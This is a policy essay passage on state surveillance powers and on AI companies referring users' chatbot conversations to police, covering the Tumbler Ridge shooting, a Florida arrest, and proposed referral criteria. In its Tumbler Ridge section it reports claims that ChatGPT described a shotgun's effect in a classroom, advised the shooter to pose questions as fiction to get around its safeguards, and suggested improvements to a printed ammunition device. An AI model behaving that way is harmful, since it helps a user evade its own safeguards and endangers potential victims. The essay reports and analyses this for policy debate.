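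The House of Representatives voted in April to renew the law until 2029, with criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules but no warrant requirement. The Senate refused in June to take up the bill, which also contained an unrelated ban on a digital currency. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that in mid-November it was still unclear whether Congress would put a renewal into the annual defence bill. Reformers object that doing so would prevent a separate vote on warrants. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* He still wanted Congress to act soon, in case communications companies began refusing to cooperate. His testimony is weak evidence of how useful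 the law is, since the old orders were still in force.

The EU has been negotiating its proposal on detecting child abuse material since 2022. Under the original version, a court or an independent authority could have ordered companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. Each order would have lasted up to two years for abuse images and one year for grooming. By late 2026 the negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagreed about how far companies may scan other messages voluntarily, and Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, reports that a sixth round of talks in September ended without agreement.

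The European Parliament wants searches to cover only known abuse images and to target individual users with a judge's approval. Markéta Gregorová, one of its negotiators, said that any text allowing mass surveillance would be unlawful and fail in court (*EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). The Irish government, chairing the talks for the member states, proposed on 27 November to make voluntary scanning permanent and to add detection orders aimed at particular users or parts of a service (heise online's *Chat scanning*). As of early December, the next round of talks was due on the 8th.

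### Safeguards that might make emergency powers acceptable

Someone who thinks a catastrophic threat could justify monitoring will want to limit who can use it, for what and for how long. The most common safeguard is approval by a judge or another independent person, who can refuse a request that an agency would have granted itself, but this works only if the agency asks. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes an undisclosed ruling that criticised American agencies for using filtering tools to find Americans' messages without recording these as searches, so auditors could not check them. Meanwhile, the FBI's director had claimed that more than 99 per cent of its searches followed the rules. Software that automatically recorded every search, whatever tool an official used, would make that claim easier to test.

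A rule about purposes would let officials use the system only against mass killing. A government can easily break a promise to limit use in this way if the law allows other uses. Singapore's ministers had said that the country's Covid app would be used only to trace contacts, but in January 2021 the government admitted that police could legally obtain the data for criminal investigations and had done so in a murder case. After public anger, parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime. A rule for catastrophic threats would therefore need to override ordinary police powers from the start. It would also rule out Bostrom's suggestion that operators practise on burglary and fraud. Officials would sometimes have to ignore evidence of a terrible crime, which many people would find hard to accept if the crime were murder.

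Telling people afterwards that the state monitored them lets them challenge the surveillance. American police who tap a phone in a criminal investigation must normally tell the people named in the order within 90 days of its end, though a judge can postpone this. Notifying everyone in a bulk programme would tell them little, since the whole population would get the same notice. In *Big Brother Watch*, the European judges accepted that a tribunal could replace notification if anyone who suspected surveillance could complain to it without proof. For a catastrophic-threat programme, it would make more sense to notify only people whose messages an official had read, once doing so could no longer warn a plotter.

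Expiry dates let legislators end a power without repealing it, but their record is mixed. Britain passed a Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until 2000, when it passed a permanent law. The Patriot Act of 2001 set an expiry date for 16 American surveillance powers, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It renewed the other two several times but let them lapse in 2020. Canada's parliament let special powers of preventive arrest expire in 2007 and brought them back six years later.

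The exception that the EU's court created for national security is also supposed to be temporary. France used it in 2021 to order companies to keep everyone's connection records for a year, and issued new orders in 2022 and 2023. Each order may have been justified, since France faced a continuing threat from terrorists. But a series of one-year orders affects people in much the same way as a permanent law.

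The EU's permission for voluntary scanning has followed a similar course. It began in 2021 as a three-year exemption from privacy rules, which legislators later extended to April 2026. In March 2026 the European Parliament rejected a further extension by 307 votes to 306, as Mondaq's *Chat Control* recounts, and the exemption ended on 3 April. In July more members voted against reviving it than for it, but the EU still adopted a new interim regulation that month, valid until April 2028.

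Even so, expiry dates have had some effect. Congress would probably not have debated warrants so intensely in 2026 if Section 702 had been permanent, and the lapse gave reformers bargaining power. Officials may still look for a way around an expired law. Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order authorising surveillance, if necessary, to fill the gap.

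Emergency powers have ended most easily when everyone could see that the emergency was over. Britain let most of its temporary Covid powers expire in 2022 and closed its contact-tracing app the following year, when vaccines had made the disease much less deadly. A monitoring programme against engineered pathogens might never reach such a point, because a year without an attack could mean either that it had deterred attackers or that there were none to deter. Legislators could require the government to produce new evidence of a specific threat before each renewal. This would stop officials from renewing the programme out of habit, but it might also end a programme that was preventing attacks by people nobody had identified.

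## Private conversations with AI systems and reports to the police

Companies that run AI chatbots already decide which private conversations to report to the police. They store what users write, scan it with other software and let some employees read it, though users may feel that they are writing to nobody. If the employees think a user is dangerous, the company may tell the police without being asked. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026) calls this *proactive referral*. American law generally permits it in an emergency but does not require it, so each company sets its own threshold.

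### The Tumbler Ridge killings

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people at a house and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had suspended her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its software flagged conversations about violent scenarios. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case* summarises. Some saw signs of real violence and urged the company's leaders to warn the police, but the leaders decided not to.

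OpenAI later explained that it contacted the police only when it saw "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account had not seemed to meet that threshold. Its statement, reported in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), also said that it did not report more people because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and reports raise privacy concerns.

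Suspending the account did not keep her off ChatGPT. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police published her name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have saved anyone, since the police might have found no grounds to act. Better detection software would not have helped at that point, because OpenAI had already flagged her first account. As Cheon and colleagues point out, whether OpenAI reported her depended on where it had set its threshold.

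In September 2026 the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had vividly described to the Tumbler Ridge shooter how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and had advised her to present her questions as fiction to get around its safeguards. Winnipeg Free Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the article does not describe its sources. A second *Mother Jones* report, in November, described the chatbot praising an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and advising her how to improve it. If these reports are accurate, OpenAI failed both to stop its product from helping her and to warn anyone. A company can stop its product from giving such help without telling the police about any of its users.

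### The arrest in Florida

On 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Lee County, Florida, wrote to Anthropic's chatbot Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Early the next morning, another message from her account mentioned a new gun. Anthropic reported the messages, and deputies arrested her at home without incident. She told investigators that she used Claude as a kind of diary and reportedly denied meaning to attack anyone, according to the Polish station RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*. No court had ruled on her guilt when the press reported the arrest in early October.

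Cheon and colleagues divide the path from a conversation to a prosecution into five stages:

1. *Conversation.* The user writes to the model, and the company stores what she writes.
2. *Detection.* A program scans the conversation for signs of danger and flags it.
3. *Review.* An employee reads the flagged messages and decides whether the danger is serious enough to report.
4. *Referral.* The company gives the police some or all of the conversation and details of the account.
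5. *Subsequent use.* The police investigate, and prosecutors may use the conversation in court.

The Tumbler Ridge case stopped at the third stage. The Florida case went through the first four stages and reached a felony charge by 30 September, four days after the first message.

The charge may not fit the Florida statute, which covers written threats that someone sends or posts "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. A threat in a paper diary that nobody else can open would probably fall outside the statute. Prosecutors can argue that Anthropic's reviewers could view the woman's messages, but then the company's monitoring would be part of what made her private writing a crime. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court also required prosecutors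 in threat cases to prove at least that the speaker consciously disregarded the risk that others would take the words as a threat. Someone who believed that only a program would read her words may not have consciously disregarded that risk.

Mistakes at this stage can do lasting harm. Police in Lee County arrested at least two dozen children under the same statute between the start of 2020 and late 2022 (McArthur, 2022, *Felony or free speech*). In one disputed case, a 12-year-old boy with autism spent a night in jail over an emailed threat that his family and lawyer said he had not sent, according to Levy (2021), *‘Shoddy’ police work led to arrest of autistic child over threat at*.

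In August 2026 Anthropic told the San Francisco police about a user who had threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and said he had bought a rifle. The police did not arrest the user. OpenAI reported a Florida man who had written to ChatGPT about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to charges including written threats to kill, and a court sentenced him to eight years' probation. A conviction for making a threat does not show that an attack would have followed, so these cases provide little evidence of how many lives referrals save.

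### What companies and governments changed

Later in February 2026, OpenAI wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that it would strengthen its rules on contacting the police and set up a direct line to Canadian officers. It had already made its criteria more flexible. It explained in an April notice that it might report someone who never stated the target, means or timing of an attack, if there could still be an imminent and credible risk.

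Companies have also introduced alerts that go to someone other than the police. Since May, OpenAI has let users name a trusted contact, whom it may notify if a conversation suggests a serious risk of self-harm. A trained employee checks each notification first, and the contact does not see the conversation. In July Meta announced alerts for the parents of teenagers who show signs of distress. Meta alerts the parents even when the teenager's meaning is unclear.

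British Columbia sued OpenAI in September for not warning the police about Van Rootselaar. The government that brought the case has since lost an election, and on 19 November its departing attorney general asked the incoming premier to continue the lawsuit, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026). Florida had sued the company in June, partly over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. If these lawsuits succeed, AI companies will have a strong financial reason to report more people, even if no legislature requires it.

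The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June. It would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require them to have protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence (paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026)). A parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses on 19 November (CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital* (2026)). Another Canadian bill would require electronic service providers to keep more customer data and would make it easier for police to obtain that data, in some cases without a warrant. The Senate proposed amendments to it on 25 November (The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026)). That bill concerns information that officials request, so it would not settle when a company should contact them without being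 asked.

### Judging a disclosure by its setting

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, set out in a 2004 article and a 2010 book, gives a way to assess each stage separately. She holds that people always share information in some setting, such as a hospital or a friendship, and that each setting has norms about where the information may go. Passing information on violates privacy if it breaks those norms. Whether it does depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what condition it is passed on, such as consent or confidentiality. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her depression, but he would betray her trust if he told her employer, even if only the recipient were different.

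The theory is harder to apply to chatbots because nobody has settled what the norms are. One user may treat a chatbot as a diary and another as a search engine. Cheon and colleagues therefore start from a principle of protection, under which a company may use conversations to generate replies but must justify any other use. They accept scanning and review to prevent abuse if the company discloses the scope and standards, but they set strict conditions for reporting conversations to the state. They acknowledge that this baseline is a normative choice, not a finding about what users expect. Someone who started from the norms of a public message board, where companies routinely monitor posts, would ask companies for much less justification.

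They derive eight criteria from this baseline and from American rules on breaking confidentiality to prevent harm. A *presumptive* criterion allows only narrow exceptions that the company has published in advance.

| Criterion | What it asks for | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The danger is to life or physical safety | Required |
| Imminence | The harm is about to happen | Presumptive |
| Identifiable target | It is clear which person, place or group is at risk | Presumptive |
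| Judgement | A human decides from facts in the conversation, and the company publishes which facts count | Required |
| Recipient | The police receive only cases of risk to others, not self-harm | Recommended |
| Minimal information | The company hands over only what is necessary and discloses what kinds of information that includes | Required |
| Subsequent use | The state separately controls any use of the conversation to punish the user for writing it | Recommended, for the state |
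| Notice | The company publishes its procedure, and tells the user about a referral once the danger has passed | Publishing required, telling the user recommended |

The Florida referral seems to meet the first three criteria, since the woman wrote that she was about to shoot people at a particular place. The Tumbler Ridge case is harder. Cheon and colleagues would waive the requirements of imminence and an identifiable target where a conversation shows concrete preparations, such as buying a gun for an attack, and a human confirms that the user intends the attack and could realistically carry it out. Whether OpenAI should have reported Van Rootselaar under this rule depends on whether the conversations its employees read in June 2025 showed preparations or only violent scenarios.

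### What six companies disclose

Three of the study's authors then compared the criteria with 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. They left out the criterion that only the state can meet and judged the two kinds of notice separately, so each made 48 judgements, eight for each company. All three agreed on 41, and a majority decided the rest.

OpenAI was the only company whose documents limited referrals to imminent risks to life or physical safety, and the only one to state that humans decide whether to refer someone. Anthropic's privacy policy also allowed disclosure to prevent serious harm to property. Google and xAI did not specify who would receive the information. No company required an identifiable target, published the specific facts that lead to a referral, or promised to tell users afterwards.

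Even OpenAI's limits are uncertain. The company sets them out in a safety notice, but its privacy policy, updated later, permits sharing information with governments for other purposes, such as protecting its property. OpenAI does not state which document takes priority. Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the safety notice, but the three evaluators had at first given it to the broader privacy policy. On that reading, no company had limited referrals to imminent danger or to risks to life.

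Companies' practices may also differ from their public documents. Anthropic does not promise in its documents that a human will decide whether to refer a user, but according to the arrest report, a human review team made the decision in Florida. Another company might publish precise criteria and ignore them. The study does not measure how many people the companies report or how often they are wrong. The three evaluators acknowledge that their agreement is limited evidence because they all followed the same guidelines. The findings do establish that a user who reads everything these companies publish still cannot tell what would lead to a report about her.

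### Therapists, email and social platforms

The best-known duty to break a confidence comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. The state's supreme court held that when a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect that person. The police already knew about the student when he killed Tarasoff, so a duty to protect can require more than a report to the police.

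A therapist knows her patient and can ask him what he meant. She may also be able to see him more often or arrange hospital treatment. An employee at an AI company who reviews a flagged conversation usually has only the text and the account's history. If the company had a therapist's duty to protect, it would be acting on much weaker evidence and have fewer ways to help before calling the police.

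American police generally need a warrant to obtain the contents of emails, though a provider may volunteer them if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Emailed threats also usually have a recipient who can report them. In November 2026 someone emailed threats to the sheriff of Miami-Dade County, and detectives made an emergency request to Google for the account's records. Agents located a suspect in a hotel that night, according to CBS News' *Central Florida man accused of emailing threats to Miami-Dade Sheriff Rosie Cordero-Stutz*. He has pleaded not guilty.

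Social platforms monitor posts under their own rules, and other people can read them. CBS News' *Miami man accused of posting antisemitic death threats against Rep. Carlos Gimenez* reports that the US Capitol Police found threats against a congressman on X in October. American law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, even if no one is in immediate danger, but it has no similar rule for threats.

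A threat that someone types to a chatbot reaches nobody else unless the company looks for it. This makes a report to the police more valuable, because there may be no other warning. It also makes the writer less blameworthy, because she has frightened nobody and may never have meant to.

### The case for confidential conversations

In 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an "AI privilege", so that talking to an AI would be like talking to a doctor or lawyer. A legal privilege would limit what courts could force a company to reveal, but the company could still volunteer a conversation to the police unless a separate duty of confidentiality prevented it. OpenAI wanted exceptions for threats to life and plans to harm others. Some engineers go further and try to make it impossible for a company to report conversations. Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded Signal, has launched a chatbot called Confer,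 which he designed so that its operator cannot read what users write.

The main reason for confidentiality is that people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, mostly at Google, expected people to use AI assistants as counsellors and companions. Richards's argument about half-formed ideas applies strongly here, since someone may test a hateful or violent thought on a chatbot in order to reject it. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that some patients hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they fear forced treatment. If an angry man stops confiding in a chatbot because he fears the police, he is still angry, and the chatbot can no longer suggest that he talk to a counsellor.

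Some evidence suggests that a duty to warn can increase violence. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that American state laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims had raised homicides by about 5 per cent, perhaps because some dangerous patients avoided treatment or ended it early. One comparison between states is not conclusive, and it is unclear whether chatbots calm violent people as therapists sometimes do. Still, the estimate is a reason not to assume that every additional warning makes people safer.

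### The case for a duty to warn

The intended victim of an attack cannot protect herself from a danger she doesn't know about. If a company's employees have read the plan, they may be the only people who can warn her, and her claim to stay alive is stronger than the writer's claim to secrecy. In a 2026 article that Cheon and colleagues discuss, Anat Lior proposes that AI companies could owe a narrow duty to protect or warn, modelled on *Tarasoff* and applied by courts case by case.

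A legal duty could also make referral more accountable. Theodore Christakis objects that companies now make these decisions in private, under emergency rules designed for email, and rarely disclose their criteria, the number of referrals or their error rates. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 does not count the referrals the company made on its own initiative. A legislature could require companies to disclose those figures and debate the threshold for referral in public.

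The danger is that companies would report too many people. If a company could lose a lawsuit over an attack it failed to report, but lost nothing by reporting a harmless user, its lawyers would advise it to report every doubtful case. About a tenth of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025, so even a very low rate of false alarms would produce many reports. A law could reduce this pressure by protecting companies that carefully review a case and decide in good faith not to report it.

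A duty to act on what employees already know also differs greatly from a duty to search. *Tarasoff* requires therapists to respond to a danger they recognise, or ought to recognise, in their own patients, and the American rule on child abuse material does not require companies to search for it. If the law required companies to scan every conversation for threats, it would be mandating bulk surveillance. A duty limited to known dangers intrudes much less, though a company could escape it by looking less carefully or by adopting a design like Confer's.

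The stronger case is therefore for a narrow duty to warn about serious and specific dangers that a human reviewer has recognised, with confidentiality for everything else. Cheon and colleagues also propose that a judge should have to approve any use of a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself, which would have mattered in Florida. The police could still visit someone who had threatened a shooting, and prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of another crime. But a person who had only confided a violent thought would be less likely to get a criminal record for it.

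### Where the main positions lead

Persson and Savulescu would see nothing wrong with a reviewer learning what the woman in Florida wrote, because learning something is not an act and Anthropic did not break into anything of hers to read it. They would ask whether the practice does more good than harm, which nobody can answer without the missing figures. In Macnish's view, the woman had lost privacy by the time a human reviewer read her messages, before the police knew about them.

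Republican political theorists would focus on the companies' discretion. Anthropic's consumer terms let the company report users at its sole discretion, so users depend on its good judgement even if it only ever reports real dangers. Published criteria that the company could not change alone would reduce this dependence, as would telling users after it had reported them.

People who fear surveillance powers can also object that when police accept referrals, they benefit from a search of millions of conversations that they might need warrants to carry out themselves. Most privacy policies are also worded broadly enough that companies could extend their reports from threats of murder to theft or fraud without revising the policies.

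Bostrom's argument gives some support to referring conversations to the police, but it requires much greater reliability than any company offers, partly because a careful attacker can use an open model instead.

### Screening for help with weapons of mass destruction

Asking a chatbot how to make a virus more contagious is closer to ordering DNA than to confiding in a therapist. The person asking needs something from the company, which can refuse to provide it without telling anyone. Wrongly refusing a student's question loses her some time, but wrongly reporting someone to the police may bring armed deputies to her door. Someone who threatens to shoot a person isn't asking for help, however, so refusing to answer does little to prevent the shooting.

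Screening for dangerous technical questions also reveals less about people's private lives. Few users ask how to assemble a virus, and many of those who do are scientists who could prove where they work to get fuller answers. People who favour overseeing dangerous work can therefore support it for the same reasons they support checks on DNA orders. Even a strong defender of confidential conversations could accept such screening if the software only blocked the answer and kept no record of who asked.

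Reporting such users to the police is harder to justify. When someone writes that she will shoot a named person tonight, the police know whom to protect and that they must act quickly. The microbiologist may ask only the technical questions that a vaccine researcher would ask. People like her are also much rarer than people who threaten ordinary violence, so a larger share of the reports would concern innocent users.

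The usual thresholds for reporting also fit this danger badly. A pathogen might take months to make and could kill anyone, so a company that waited for an imminent attack on an identifiable target might report it too late. The exception for concrete preparations fits better, especially if other evidence supports the suspicion. A company could ask a user whose messages were worrying to explain her work before telling anyone, and could report her if she also claimed to have obtained dangerous material and expressed a wish to kill. The number of lives at stake justifies investigating weaker suspicions than an ordinary threat would, but not arresting someone on them.

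Publishing the criteria for referral is also riskier for catastrophic threats than for ordinary ones. Cheon and colleagues want companies to disclose the facts that lead to a referral but not the details of their detection software. Someone planning an ordinary attack learns little from reading that naming a victim and a date may lead to a police report. A list of the laboratory questions that attract attention would help an attacker much more, so companies could show it only to an independent regulator and publish their referral totals, including false alarms.
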